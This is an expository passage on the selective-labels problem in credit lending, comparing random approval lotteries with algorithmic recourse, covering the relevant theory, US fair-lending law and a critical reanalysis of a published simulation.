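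## What theory says about the price of approving people at random

To find out how well an excluded group would repay, a lender has to lend to some people in that group while its model still predicts a loss. Theorists disagree about how much of this lending is worthwhile, mainly because they count its cost differently.

### Why a fixed rule can stay wrong

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, look for the approval rule that earns a lender the most. A rule π gives an applicant with features x a probability π(x) of approval. The lender gains 1 − c on a repaid loan, loses c on a default and gets nothing from a refusal, so its expected profit per applicant is

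u(π) = E[π(x) × (P(Y = 1 | x) − c)].

The number c is the repayment rate at which the lender breaks even. Kilbertus and colleagues then subtract a fairness penalty, (λ/2)(b₀ − b₁)², where b₀ and b₁ could be the approval rates of two demographic groups and λ sets how much the gap matters.

If the lender knew everyone's true chance of repaying, it would need no randomness. Without the penalty, the best rule would approve everyone whose chance was at least c and reject everyone else. But the lender's data come from its previous rule and leave out people whom that rule always rejected. If some of those people would repay often enough to be profitable, a new rule that keeps rejecting them looks as good on the old data as one that approves them. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that in that case some rule will score best on the old data but be worse than the true optimum.

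Retraining may not fix a rule that is too strict. Kilbertus and colleagues call an update *non-exploring* if the new rule approves nobody whom the old rule rejected. If the first rule is too strict and each update has at most a 1% chance of exploring, the lender has at most a 12% chance of holding the best rule after twelve updates. Some learning algorithms change a model only when it makes errors on its training data, so they stop exploring once the model fits the approved borrowers perfectly. But most credit models never fit that well. A logistic regression also extrapolates from approved applicants to rejected ones, and may approve some of them by luck. So the theorem shows only that a fixed rule *can* stay wrong forever.

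Kilbertus and colleagues use American credit scores, which run from 300 to 820 in their data, to illustrate the problem. A new bank breaks even at a 70% repayment rate but doesn't know how scores relate to repayment. It starts with a cautious cut-off, observes the borrowers above it, and fits a model. When the starting cut-off was 650 or higher, the resulting decisions were essentially useless, however much data the bank collected. Lower starting cut-offs could lead to nearly optimal decisions.

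An *exploring* policy fixes this by giving every kind of applicant some chance of approval, however small. The lender can correct its data by dividing each outcome by the chance of observing it, so a borrower who had a 1% chance of a loan counts as 100 similar applicants. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that, with this correction, data from any exploring policy are enough to find a rule as close as we like to the best one. They assume that no unrecorded factor influences both approval and repayment.

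The lender can approve everyone the model expects to repay and randomise only among the rest. Approving every hundredth rejected applicant instead would also work, so chance isn't strictly necessary. The main practical problem is noise, because if each randomly approved borrower counts as 100 people, a few unexpected defaults can change the estimate a lot.

### When the best policy gives up on a group

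The objective of Kilbertus and colleagues measures how good the final rule is and leaves out what the lender loses while learning it. Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, counts both. If aᵢ is 1 when the lender approves applicant i and yᵢ is 1 when that applicant repays, Wei maximises

E[Σᵢ γⁱ aᵢ (yᵢ − c)],

where γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later profits count for less.

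An earlier version, Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, solves this for a group whose members all look the same to the lender. After n outcomes, the lender estimates that a share p̂ of the group repays. The value of being able to lend to the group is

V(n, p̂) = max{0, p̂ − c + γ[p̂ V₊ + (1 − p̂) V₋]},

where V₊ and V₋ are the values after one more repayment and one more default. The lender should approve the next member if the second expression in the braces is positive, and otherwise stop. Randomising can't improve on this, because if the next loan is worth making, a 1% chance of making it only delays the benefit. Early on, the policy approves people even when p̂ is below c, since the estimate may be too low. As outcomes accumulate, the bar rises towards c. Once the lender stops, it gets no new data, so it never starts again.

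Suppose c = 0.6, γ = 0.9, and the lender starts by considering every repayment rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. Its first estimate is 0.5, so it expects to lose 0.1 on the first loan. If the borrower repays, the estimate rises to 2/3, and continuing to lend is worth at least (2/3 − 0.6) ÷ 0.1, or about 0.67. The lender puts the chance of repayment at one half, so this future lending is worth at least 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.30 today. That exceeds the expected loss, so the lender makes the first loan. If the borrower defaults, the estimate falls to 1/3 and the next loan would lose 0.27 on average. Even if that loan revealed the group's exact repayment rate, the knowledge would be worth only 0.19, so the lender stops for good.

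If the group's true repayment rate is 80%, there is a one in five chance that the first borrower defaults and the lender never lends to the group again, even though doing so would be profitable. The lender's best policy can therefore create an excluded group, and the lender would be right, by its own objective, not to check again.

This especially affects small groups, because the discount applies to every applicant. If a group makes up 1% of applicants, about 100 people apply between one member and the next. By the standard formula for random arrivals, a discount of 0.1% per applicant then becomes about 9% per member of the group, close to the 10% in the example. Wei runs a separate policy for each combination of features, with its own effective discount factor calculated this way. When there are too many combinations, Wei uses a model to estimate the repayment rate and refits it to resampled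 data to measure how uncertain the estimate is. In experiments on lending and criminal-justice data, these policies earned more than the alternatives Wei tried.

Without discounting, by contrast, Wei proves that a lender maximising its average profit over an infinite future should always keep some chance of approving the group, because any finite cost of learning eventually becomes negligible. This agrees with Kilbertus and colleagues, but it gives a lender little guidance, since the theorem doesn't distinguish between a 1% chance of approval and approving everyone.

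Both the random and non-random approaches approve some people whose estimated chance of repaying is below break-even, which produces the missing outcomes. They differ in how much they rely on the lender's starting data. Wei suggests basing the first estimate on outcomes the lender already has. If those records contain only the group's defaulters, as in Chien and colleagues' example of unrepresentative data, the estimate is zero and Wei's policy never makes a loan. A lottery that doesn't use the estimate would still approve some people from the group.

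### The wait and the number of loans

If a group makes up a share g of rejected applicants and the lender reverses a share α of rejections at random, it needs 1 ÷ (gα) rejections on average to see one outcome from the group. If both shares are 1%, that is 10,000 rejections, and the wait depends on how quickly they accumulate.

| Rejections per period | Random approvals per period | Average wait for one outcome | Average wait for 50 outcomes |
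|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 periods | 5,000 periods |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 periods | 500 periods |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 period | 50 periods |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | Under 1 period | Half a period |

If a period lasts two years, the small lender in the first row would wait two centuries, on average, for its first outcome. After 10,000 rejections, there is a 37% chance that it has approved nobody from the group. It would need about 30,000 rejections to have a 95% chance of approving at least one person.

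One outcome would not be enough anyway. In the example with noisy records, the lender had 42 recorded repayments and 58 recorded defaults from a group that really repays 70% of the time. Suppose it now records outcomes correctly. It needs 40 new ones, 28 of them repayments, just to bring the recorded repayment rate back to one half. (If it keeps misrecording 40% of repayments, the rate stays at 42% however many people it approves, so random approval can't fix that kind of error.)

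Fifty outcomes is a reasonable target in this case. If 35 of the 50 borrowers repay, the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points, which puts the group's repayment rate above one half. For a group that repays 55% of the time, getting the margin down to 5 points would require about 380 outcomes.

To get 50 outcomes from a group that makes up 1% of rejections, the lender has to make about 5,000 random approvals. Raising α shortens the wait but doesn't change this number. If the lender knows which group to look at, it needs only 50 approvals. If two-thirds of the borrowers approved at random default, roughly the rate in Monedo's random sample, the 5,000 approvals would produce about 3,300 defaults, while 50 loans to a group that repays 70% of the time would produce 15.

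This comparison slightly understates the lottery's value, because the 5,000 loans also provide information about every other rejected group. But a lender that already suspects the model is wrong about one group, such as people without a credit history, has good reason to test that group directly.

### Favouring the lowest scores

Whether the inverse-probability lottery finds an excluded group faster depends on where the group's scores lie.

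Suppose the model predicts a 5% chance of repayment for the group and a 25% chance for everyone else it rejects. The weights are 20 and 4, so the group receives 4.8% of random approvals instead of the 1% it would get with equal chances, and the lender needs about 1,040 approvals to see 50 outcomes from the group. If the model instead predicts 45% for the group, just short of approval, the group's share falls to 0.56% and the lender needs almost 9,000 approvals, more than with equal chances. Chien and colleagues recommend the weighted lottery when the model may be badly wrong about the group, and equal chances as the safer general choice. In their simulations, each did better in some settings.

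If the model is right about most people, the weighted lottery's effect on defaults is easy to calculate. Under equal chances, the expected repayment rate is the average of the applicants' chances of repaying. Under inverse weighting, it is their harmonic mean, which is never higher. For the three applicants described earlier, with chances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the expected default rate rises from 77% to 83%. The extra risk falls on the applicants with the lowest scores, who may be the least able to absorb a default. Chien and colleagues point out that applicants who learn how the lottery works could also make their applications look worse on purpose.

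### Objections to a lottery

One objection is that a lottery treats identical people differently. Of two applicants with the same income and debts, only one may get a loan. Defenders can reply that both had the same opportunity because their chances were equal. Chien and colleagues think this difference in treatment may be acceptable in lending, but warn that randomly deciding which defendants to release could violate the equal-treatment guarantee in the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution. Kilbertus and colleagues also consider it unacceptable to release defendants by coin flip.

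Policies without randomness can still treat identical people differently. Under Wei's policy, people who apply early get the benefit of the doubt and later applicants with the same features may not, which Wei calls "sequence unfairness". Approving every hundredth rejected applicant has a similar effect. A rule that always treats identical people alike avoids this problem, but any mistake it makes about them affects them all. Recourse has an advantage here because everyone can see what they need to do and decide whether to do it.

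A stronger objection seems to be that random approval harms borrowers who take it as a sign that they can afford the loan. The lender could tell borrowers that it approved them at random, and keep the loans small. But telling them might change who accepts, and the lender may not learn from small loans how people would handle large ones.

The profit formulas don't determine how much harm is acceptable. Wei notes that c could include the borrower's losses from a default as well as the lender's, which would raise the break-even rate and reduce exploration. But Wei, like Kilbertus and colleagues, sets the unobservable cost of a refusal to zero. The formulas therefore leave out the loss to good borrowers whom the lender rejects, who are the people exploration is meant to help.

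### Explaining a refusal under US law

Chien and colleagues also worry that lenders would struggle to justify a random decision to applicants who lose the draw. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to notify applicants of a decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the stated reasons for a refusal to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Lenders may not omit any principal reason.

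A lottery limited to people below the approval line seems compatible with this duty. An applicant who loses the draw still fell below the line for reasons such as high debt and a short credit history, and the lender can report those reasons truthfully. A lender that also rejected some people above the line at random would have more difficulty complying, since the accurate reason for those rejections would be chance. The commentary does not mention lotteries, so a lender could not be certain that a regulator would accept even the first design if the lender did not disclose the draw.

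The duty to explain is also much weaker than a duty to provide recourse. A lender may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. It must disclose a factor such as the age of the applicant's car if that was an actual reason, even when its connection to creditworthiness is unclear. The notice lists what the model used, which may not help an applicant become a safer borrower.

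The law matters more for targeted exploration. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, a final rule of April 22, 2026 bars lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex as the common characteristic in special purpose credit programmes, which extend credit to groups with particular needs. A lender that suspected its model of excluding borrowers of one race could therefore not use such a programme to make its 50 test loans to them. A programme for people without a credit history would avoid those four characteristics, though the rule adds other restrictions. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, concludes that the rule practically ends special purpose credit programmes at for-profit lenders.

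The same rule removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and stated that the Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact, where a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group. This probably weakens a lender's legal incentive to look for groups its model excludes by accident. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, but is being challenged in court. NCLC describes a case in the District of Columbia that seeks to vacate it, and *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports a lawsuit that two organisations filed in Massachusetts on October 29.

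### Estimating the missing outcomes instead

A lender can sometimes estimate how rejected people would have repaid without approving anyone at random. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) does this using differences between decision-makers. Suppose a bank assigns applications to loan officers at random, and the most lenient officer approves 40% of applicants with certain features, of whom 70% repay. Then at least 28% of all applicants with those features would repay. The rate could be as high as 88% if everyone the officer rejected would also have repaid. The method assumes that, among applicants with the same recorded features, the choice of officer is unrelated to hidden factors or to the outcome. If every officer rejects the whole group, the possible repayment rate ranges from 0% to 100%, and the method can't narrow it down.

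*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) estimates the best available trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. The method gives exact answers only if approval is unrelated to repayment among people with the same recorded features. This fails if a loan officer uses something from an interview that isn't in the file. The method can then give only a range, and only for certain ways of measuring error. It also requires *strict overlap*, which means that every kind of applicant has a chance of approval above some positive minimum, and an excluded group has no such chance.

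*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies a lender that wants to stay fair while its decisions change the population. The paper first shows that the lender can't measure fairness using approved people alone. *Equality of opportunity* requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in each demographic group. Among people already approved, that chance is 100% in every group, so the measured gap is always zero.

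Their method fills in the missing outcomes with a prediction model. Suppose the lender compares repayment rates between groups 1 and 0. If it rejects a share r of a group, and the model's predictions for those rejected people are too high by ε on average, then

observed gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀).

Suppose both groups repay equally often, but the lender rejects 90% of group 1 and underestimates the repayment rate of those it rejects by 20 points. If its predictions for group 0 are accurate, it will see a gap of 18 points that doesn't exist. Errors in the other direction could hide a real gap. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the true gap is at most ω if the observed gap and the error term are each at most ω/2.

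The lender can't observe the prediction error among people it rejects. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate it from people approved under earlier rules, giving more weight to those who resemble the rejected. This again requires overlap, meaning everyone the lender might now reject must have had some chance of approval before. They also assume that each group's response to decisions stays stable over time. Their algorithm, SELLF, still depends on exploration, because it rewards keeping approved and rejected applicants similar, which leads the lender to approve some people it is unsure about.

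The test of SELLF used a simulated lending market with starting credit scores based on real data. Scores rose after a repayment and fell after a default, and each lender began with 1,000 units of money.

| Method | Gap in equality of opportunity | Money at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 0.38 | 1,625 |
| Fairness method that sees every outcome | 0.05 | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 |
| SELLF with outright rejections | 0.05 | 1,326 |

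SELLF earned about 60% less profit than the profit-only lender. Most of this loss probably comes from enforcing equal opportunity rather than from the missing outcomes, since the fairness method that had access to every outcome earned even less. The version in the last row rejected anyone whose chance of approval fell below 25%, which violates the overlap assumption. It still did well here, but the theorem no longer guarantees that result, and a group whose members all fell below the cut-off would get no loans. Training each lender took 500,000 simulated decisions, and Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that deploying a policy just so that it can learn may not be feasible in high-stakes settings.

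## A simulation that sets recourse against random approval

Theories of recourse mostly assume that the lender sees everyone's outcomes, and theories of exploration mostly assume that rejected applicants don't change. Chien and colleagues tested both recourse and random approval in one simulation. Recourse usually got more people approved, and sooner, even when the model's features didn't cause repayment, but random approval usually left the lender with a more accurate model. These results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that recourse costs less than randomisation when the features are causal.

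### The simulated lender

The simulation runs for 12 periods, or 24 years if a period is two years, which Chien and colleagues call the norm in lending. In each period, 100 new people apply, and everyone the lender has turned down so far reapplies. The lender repeats the cycle of fitting, predicting and collecting with an approval threshold of one half. Its model is a logistic regression, which adds up an applicant's weighted features and converts the total into a probability.

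Chien and colleagues create the excluded group by deleting its repayers from the starting data. The group's defaulters stay in the training data for the whole run, so a remedy has to add enough repayments from the group to outweigh the defaults.

The researchers wrote the equations that produce repayment, so they can calculate how any applicant would have repaid, including after a recommended change. They ran each simulation ten times and averaged the results.

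The simulation has eight populations. In seven of them, the group is the 15% of people with the fixed marker z = 1, and applicants can change two other features, x₁ and x₂. An asterisk marks a feature that the lender wrongly treats as a cause of repayment.

| Population | What repayment depends on | What the model uses |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | x₁ + x₂ + z − 0.5 | x₁, x₂, z |
| Causal blind | x₁ + x₂ | x₁, x₂, z |
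| Causal linked | x₁ + x₂ + z − 0.5, with linked features | x₁, x₂, z |
| Causal equal | x₁ + x₂ + z − 1.5 | x₁, x₂, z |
| Mixed proxy | x₁ + x₂ + z − 0.5 | x₁, x₂*, z |
| Mixed downstream | x₁ + z − 0.5 | x₁, x₂*, z |
| Gaming | x₁ + z − 0.5 | x₁*, x₂*, z |
| German | Income, savings, loan size, loan length | Those four, plus gender, age and education |

In the causal blind population, the marker has no effect on repayment, so the model's low rating of the group is a mistake. In the gaming population, none of the model's features that applicants can change affects whether they repay. The German population has a different structure, and its excluded group is one gender.

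### The policies

Chien and colleagues compare seven remedies with two baselines. In the first baseline, the lender starts from the damaged data and only retrains. In the second, the lender starts from a fair sample and never excludes the group.

- **Recourse.** After each rejection, the applicant carries out the action that the software of Ustun and colleagues recommends and reapplies in the next period. If the retrained model rejects them anyway, they get a new recommendation and try again.
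- **Recourse with a guarantee.** The lender approves everyone who carried out the previous period's recommendation. Since all applicants act within one period, the promise only has to last that long. The guarantee works as a separate route to approval, whereas the forerunner, *Learning through Recourse under Censoring*, built it into the training of the model.
- **Uniform lottery.** The lender approves 1% of the people its model rejects, all with the same chance.
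- **Inverse-probability lottery.** The rate is again 1%, but people with lower scores have a better chance.
- **Combinations.** The last three policies are recourse with the uniform lottery, recourse with the inverse-probability lottery, and guaranteed recourse with the inverse-probability lottery.

The simulation assumes that all rejected applicants follow the lender's recommendations and come back, which favours recourse. In practice, some would ignore the advice, fail to carry it out or borrow elsewhere, so the lender would observe fewer outcomes.

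### Approvals and reapplications

The table gives the share of the excluded group's applications approved under each remedy, then the average number of reapplications among people who were rejected at first but later got a loan.

| Population | Group approval, recourse | Group approval, uniform lottery | Group approval, inverse lottery | Reapplications, recourse | Reapplications, uniform lottery | Reapplications, inverse lottery |
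|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 41.6% | 14.6% | 21.3% | 1.21 | 3.59 | 3.31 |
| Causal blind | 47.3% | 12.3% | 1.2% | 1.21 | 3.56 | 3.36 |
| Causal linked | 19.0% | 16.6% | 22.6% | 1.28 | 3.58 | 3.36 |
| Causal equal | 21.3% | 12.1% | 1.2% | 1.21 | 3.63 | 3.56 |
| Mixed proxy | 35.5% | 14.9% | 22.9% | 1.40 | 3.61 | 3.27 |
| Mixed downstream | 44.5% | 16.0% | 24.1% | 1.38 | 3.54 | 3.24 |
| Gaming | 28.4% | 17.1% | 24.5% | 1.68 | 3.54 | 3.35 |
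| German | 8.4% | 27.1% | 22.6% | 1.47 | 3.56 | 2.71 |

In the causal population, the group's applications were approved nearly three times as often under recourse as under the uniform lottery. With two-year periods, a successful reapplicant waited about two and a half years under recourse and about seven under the lottery.

Some statements in the paper's text don't match its full results. Chien and colleagues write that recourse approves more of the group than randomisation in every causal setting, but in the causal linked population the inverse-probability lottery approved more, 22.6% against 19.0%. They also write that the inverse-probability lottery approves more of the group than the uniform one in all settings, but it did so in only five of the eight populations. The baselines quoted for mixed proxy (0.4% and 65.5%) are those of the gaming population, and the correct ones are 0.3% and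 59.8%. The reapplication figures quoted for causal blind are those of causal linked.

The claim that every remedy "recovers" from exclusion is also weak, because any approval rate above zero counts as recovery. In the causal blind population, the inverse-probability lottery raised the group's approval rate from 0.2% to 1.2%, compared with 33.5% for the lender that started from a fair sample.

### Do these results depend on causal features?

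If recourse did better *because* the features are causes, its advantage should shrink or disappear in the gaming population. The advantage is smaller there, but recourse still does much better than the uniform lottery, with group approval of 28.4% against 17.1% and 1.68 reapplications against 3.54.

Group approval under recourse doesn't track causality in these populations. It averages 32% across the four causal populations and 36% across the three with non-causal features, excluding the German one. Among these seven, the smallest lead over the uniform lottery is 2.4 percentage points, in a population where every feature is a cause.

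Reapplications depend a little on whether the features are causal. Under recourse, they range from 1.21 to 1.28 in the causal populations and from 1.38 to 1.68 in the other three, because retraining more often undoes the benefit of changing a non-causal feature. But this difference is small compared with the gap between either range and the lottery's figure of about 3.5.

We should expect this from how the two remedies work. Recourse recommends actions that meet the current model's criteria, so an applicant who carries one out will usually get a loan next time, whether the action was paying off debt or opening a retirement account with ten dollars in it. An applicant in a lottery keeps the same features and has to wait for luck or a better model. Approvals and reapplications therefore mostly measure how quickly people can meet the model's criteria, rather than how quickly the model's predictions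 about them become accurate.

### What the approval rate counts

The approval rate also makes the lottery look worse than it was. Chien and colleagues divide the approvals in each period by the number of applicants, including people who are reapplying. Under a lottery, rejected people accumulate, and each counts as another rejection in every period. With recourse, most rejected people leave the applicant pool after one attempt.

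As a result, the uniform lottery in the causal population made more loans than the lender that does nothing but has a lower overall approval rate, 18.6% compared with 24.2%. The do-nothing rate appears to count only new applicants. The gap is larger in the causal blind population, where the inverse-probability lottery approved about as many people as doing nothing, but its approval rate is 9.6% instead of 29.6%. A lender that approves 30 of every 100 new applicants and nobody who returns would average about 9% over 12 periods, so a growing queue of returning applicants can account for almost the whole difference.

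A fairer comparison is how many of the 1,200 applicants ever got a loan. In the causal population, 79 applicants still had no loan at the end under recourse, 447 under the uniform lottery and 526 under the inverse-probability lottery. Recourse therefore approved about 1,120 people and the uniform lottery about 750, a ratio of 1.5. The ratio between their overall approval rates (49.5% and 18.6%) is larger, at 2.7. The paper doesn't give these counts separately for the excluded group.

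The reapplication figures have the opposite bias. They leave out everyone who never got a loan, which was more than a third of all applicants under the uniform lottery. Counting those people would make the lottery's waits look longer.

The approval rates for guaranteed recourse are also hard to reconcile with the design. In the causal population, 67 people were still without a loan at the end, presumably all from the last group of newcomers, since everyone else had a guarantee. That implies about 167 people apply in a typical period and 100 of them, or 60%, get a loan. The reported rate is 40.2%, so the calculation may have left out some approvals. If it did, the apparent drop in group approval under a guarantee, from 41.6% to 38.2%, means little.

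### Accuracy

The true AUC, which measures how well the model ranks an unbiased sample of everyone, gives a different winner.

| Population | Do nothing | Recourse | Uniform lottery | Inverse lottery | Recourse and uniform lottery | Fair start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0.671 | 0.727 | 0.738 | 0.744 | 0.738 | 0.777 |
| Causal blind | 0.729 | 0.767 | 0.757 | 0.733 | 0.766 | 0.782 |
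| Causal linked | 0.766 | 0.780 | 0.809 | 0.811 | 0.801 | 0.836 |
| Causal equal | 0.707 | 0.726 | 0.742 | 0.712 | 0.753 | 0.774 |
| Mixed proxy | 0.679 | 0.705 | 0.739 | 0.746 | 0.728 | 0.776 |
| Mixed downstream | 0.697 | 0.747 | 0.764 | 0.771 | 0.757 | 0.802 |
| Gaming | 0.697 | 0.707 | 0.763 | 0.769 | 0.732 | 0.799 |
| German | 0.572 | 0.563 | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.577 | 0.678 |

The uniform lottery produced a more accurate model than recourse in seven of the eight populations, all except causal blind. The German result should probably not count, which leaves six of seven. Its AUC of 0.986 is far above the 0.678 of a lender that never excluded anyone, which suggests that something else differed in those runs. Some of the gaps are only about 0.01, and the results table gives averages without a measure of spread, so chance may explain the smallest ones.

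Recourse did worse than the lottery, despite collecting more outcomes, because the outcomes came from different people. Recourse adds outcomes for people who have already changed. As Fokkema and colleagues stress, it moves people to the approval line, so the new data cluster there. The lottery adds outcomes for people as they were when they applied, including those far below the line, and the true AUC tests the model on this kind of people.

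If the features are causes, this may not matter much, because the relationship between features and repayment is the same before and after the action, and a logistic regression can extend it from people in its training data to people outside it. In most of these populations, the true relationship has exactly the form the regression assumes, which real lenders can't count on.

When recourse changes non-causal features, the new data can be misleading. König and colleagues measured this in their own simulations by comparing people with the same features before and after recourse. In one setting, when recommendations were to change an effect of the outcome, the chance of a good outcome for people with the same features fell by 70% to 100%. When people acted only on causes, that chance stayed the same in nearly every setting. A lender that retrains on data from people who changed an effect will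 give that feature less weight, although it may still be a good sign of repayment for new applicants, who haven't changed anything.

The simulation by Chien and colleagues fits this explanation. The uniform lottery is more accurate than recourse by an average of about 0.012 in the four causal populations and 0.036 in the three with non-causal features. The gap is largest, at 0.056, in the gaming population. The causal linked population is a partial exception to the pattern, with a larger gap than the mixed downstream population. Even so, the pattern is better evidence that causal features help recourse than the approval and reapplication figures that Chien and colleagues cite.

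### The lottery was probably larger than described

The uniform lottery's results are hard to reconcile with an exploration rate of 1%. Suppose the model approves m of every 100 new applicants, and the lender then reverses a share α of all rejections by chance. After 12 periods, the number of people still without a loan should be about

(100 − m) × [(1 − α) + (1 − α)² + … + (1 − α)¹²].

The sum in brackets is 11.2 if α is 1% and 6.5 if α is 10%. In the causal population, m should lie between the do-nothing lender's 24 and the fair-start lender's 34. A 1% lottery would then leave between about 745 and 850 people without a loan, and a 10% lottery between about 430 and 490, compared with the reported 447.

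The same calculation points to 10% in all seven populations that use the marker z. The number of reapplications also points to 10%. Over 12 periods with a constant chance of winning in each, successful reapplicants would try about 4.3 times on average in a 1% lottery and about 3.6 times in a 10% lottery. The reported averages are between 3.54 and 3.63. The simplest explanation is that the simulation used a rate of about 10%, though the published figures aren't enough to confirm it.

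If that is right, it changes how we should read both comparisons. A 10% lottery gives the excluded group an approval rate of at least 10% even if the model approves none of its members. The reported rates of 12% to 17% may therefore come mostly from the lottery and be little guide to whether the model's own decisions about the group have changed. The lottery's accuracy also required many random approvals. In the causal population, the model alone would have approved between 290 and 400 of the 1,200 applicants, so roughly 350 to 460 people must have got their loans by chance. With a 1% lottery, about 50 would have.

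The causal blind and causal equal populations give some idea of what a small lottery would achieve. The inverse-probability lottery seems to have approved only about 20 extra people in each, though it approved hundreds in the other populations. The paper doesn't explain why. The lottery's true AUC was barely higher than that of doing nothing (0.733 against 0.729 in causal blind, and 0.712 against 0.707 in causal equal), while recourse reached 0.767 and 0.726. So with a lottery as small as the one Chien and colleagues describe, recourse might well have been more accurate too, at least where the features are causes. A simulation that varied the exploration rate could test this.

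This also affects the comparison between the two lotteries. Chien and colleagues attribute the inverse-probability lottery's success to the group's very low starting scores, which is a sensible explanation for the populations where it did well. But where it failed, it had approved hardly anyone, so those failures don't show whether favouring low scores is a good idea.

### Doing better without extra loans

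The do-nothing lender is a weak baseline because it ignores the rejected applicants' features. Valdrighi and colleagues propose training on rejected applicants as well. For each one, the lender sets a range that must contain the chance of repayment, then minimises the worst error that the range allows. If the lender knows nothing about that chance, the range runs from 0 to 1, and the prediction with the smallest worst error is one half.

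In their example, a lender refuses nine in ten good borrowers. With no knowledge about the people rejected, the worst-case method would give a θ of ln(10/9), or about 0.11, instead of the ceiling. That is close to the correct value of 0, but the lender still rejects the same nine in ten people because it approves them only if θ is exactly 0.

Valdrighi and colleagues prove a bound on how far the result of a single retraining step can be from the result with full information. The bound grows with the share of people rejected and the width of the ranges. They can narrow the ranges using people the lender approved earlier, but this helps least with a group the lender has never approved. In their simulated lending market, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome. The method would have been a useful third baseline, since it requires no effort from applicants and causes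 no extra defaults.

### Good loans and bad loans

Chien and colleagues also report how many repayers and defaulters each lender approved, as multiples of the do-nothing lender's totals.

| Population | Repayers, recourse | Defaulters, recourse | Repayers, uniform lottery | Defaulters, uniform lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Causal blind | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
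| Causal linked | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Causal equal | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Mixed proxy | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Mixed downstream | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Gaming | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The multiples understate the differences because the totals appear to include the records that every lender starts with, but they can still be used to compare the quality of each remedy's extra loans. In the causal population, recourse added 60% to the number of repayers and 30% to the number of defaulters, while the lottery added 20% to each. Recourse therefore brought in about half as many extra defaulters per extra repayer as the lottery did. In the gaming population, recourse added 30% to both, so its extra loans were no better than the lottery's.

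This result comes closest to what Chien and colleagues set out to show. Recourse brings the lender better loans than random approval when the features are causes, and the advantage disappears when none of the changeable features are. Recourse does nearly as well in the two mixed populations, where only one of the two changeable features is a cause, as in the fully causal one. The published figures have only one decimal place, so these ratios are rough.

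Recourse also produced more defaults than the uniform lottery in six of these seven populations, because it approved more people. A lender with little capital might therefore prefer the lottery, especially at a rate of 1%.

### Effort without a price

Under recourse, every rejected person changes their finances, sometimes more than once, but none of the simulation's measures counts the effort this takes. Chien and colleagues acknowledge that this effort is hard to estimate and differs between people, but they could still have reported a rough figure. Ustun and colleagues designed the software partly for auditing models, which includes reporting how the effort required by recommended actions varies across a population.

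A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let r be the burden of one more reapplication, including the wait, and let e be the effort of one recommended action. If every reapplication under recourse follows one action, a successful applicant in the causal population bears a cost of 1.21 × (e + r) under recourse and 3.59 × r under the uniform lottery. Recourse is cheaper for them only if

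e < (3.59 ÷ 1.21 − 1) × r ≈ 2r.

The action must therefore be less of a burden than about two further reapplications. In the gaming population, the limit falls to 1.1 reapplications. If reapplying means two more years without credit, many people would find the action worthwhile at either limit. If it means filling in a form again next month, paying off thousands of dollars of debt to avoid it makes little sense. The calculation would favour recourse more if it included the lasting benefit of real improvement, such as having less debt, and the people in the lottery who never get a loan.

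Avasarala and colleagues do include effort in their simulations of recourse. In a loan dataset with seven features, they set the relative effort of changing education at 3, the size or length of the loan at 2, income at 1.5 and savings at 1, and they treat age and gender as unchangeable. When they lowered the weights for features late in the causal chain, people shifted their effort towards those features. When they made it impossible to change savings directly, savings still changed a good deal, because changes in other features affected them. Adding up the changes in people's features would therefore overstate their effort, since some changes follow from others. The study doesn't compare recourse with a lottery, but its effort weights could be added to the simulation by Chien and colleagues.

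In the causal blind population, group members repay exactly as often as other people with the same x₁ and x₂. Under recourse, those who would have repaid anyway must still improve their finances to make up for the model's mistake about the group. A lottery doesn't require this, but it leaves most of them waiting.

### Using both

Chien and colleagues recommend combining recourse with random approval when the lender doesn't know which features are causes. Recourse with the uniform lottery gave the excluded group its highest approval rate in all seven populations with the marker z.

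| Population | Recourse | Uniform lottery | Both | Fair start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 41.6% | 14.6% | 53.0% | 58.6% |
| Causal blind | 47.3% | 12.3% | 51.2% | 33.5% |
| Causal linked | 19.0% | 16.6% | 37.4% | 56.7% |
| Causal equal | 21.3% | 12.1% | 43.3% | 33.7% |
| Mixed proxy | 35.5% | 14.9% | 50.6% | 59.8% |
| Mixed downstream | 44.5% | 16.0% | 54.3% | 63.1% |
| Gaming | 28.4% | 17.1% | 45.3% | 65.5% |

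The lottery's own approvals can't account for all of the gain over recourse alone, which was 22 percentage points in the causal equal population and 18 in causal linked. Reversing 10% of rejections adds at most 10 points to an approval rate, and reversing 1% adds at most one. The rest of the gain probably came from a better model. The lottery supplies outcomes for group members who haven't changed anything, information that is missing under recourse alone, and it can approve people who couldn't qualify through any possible action.

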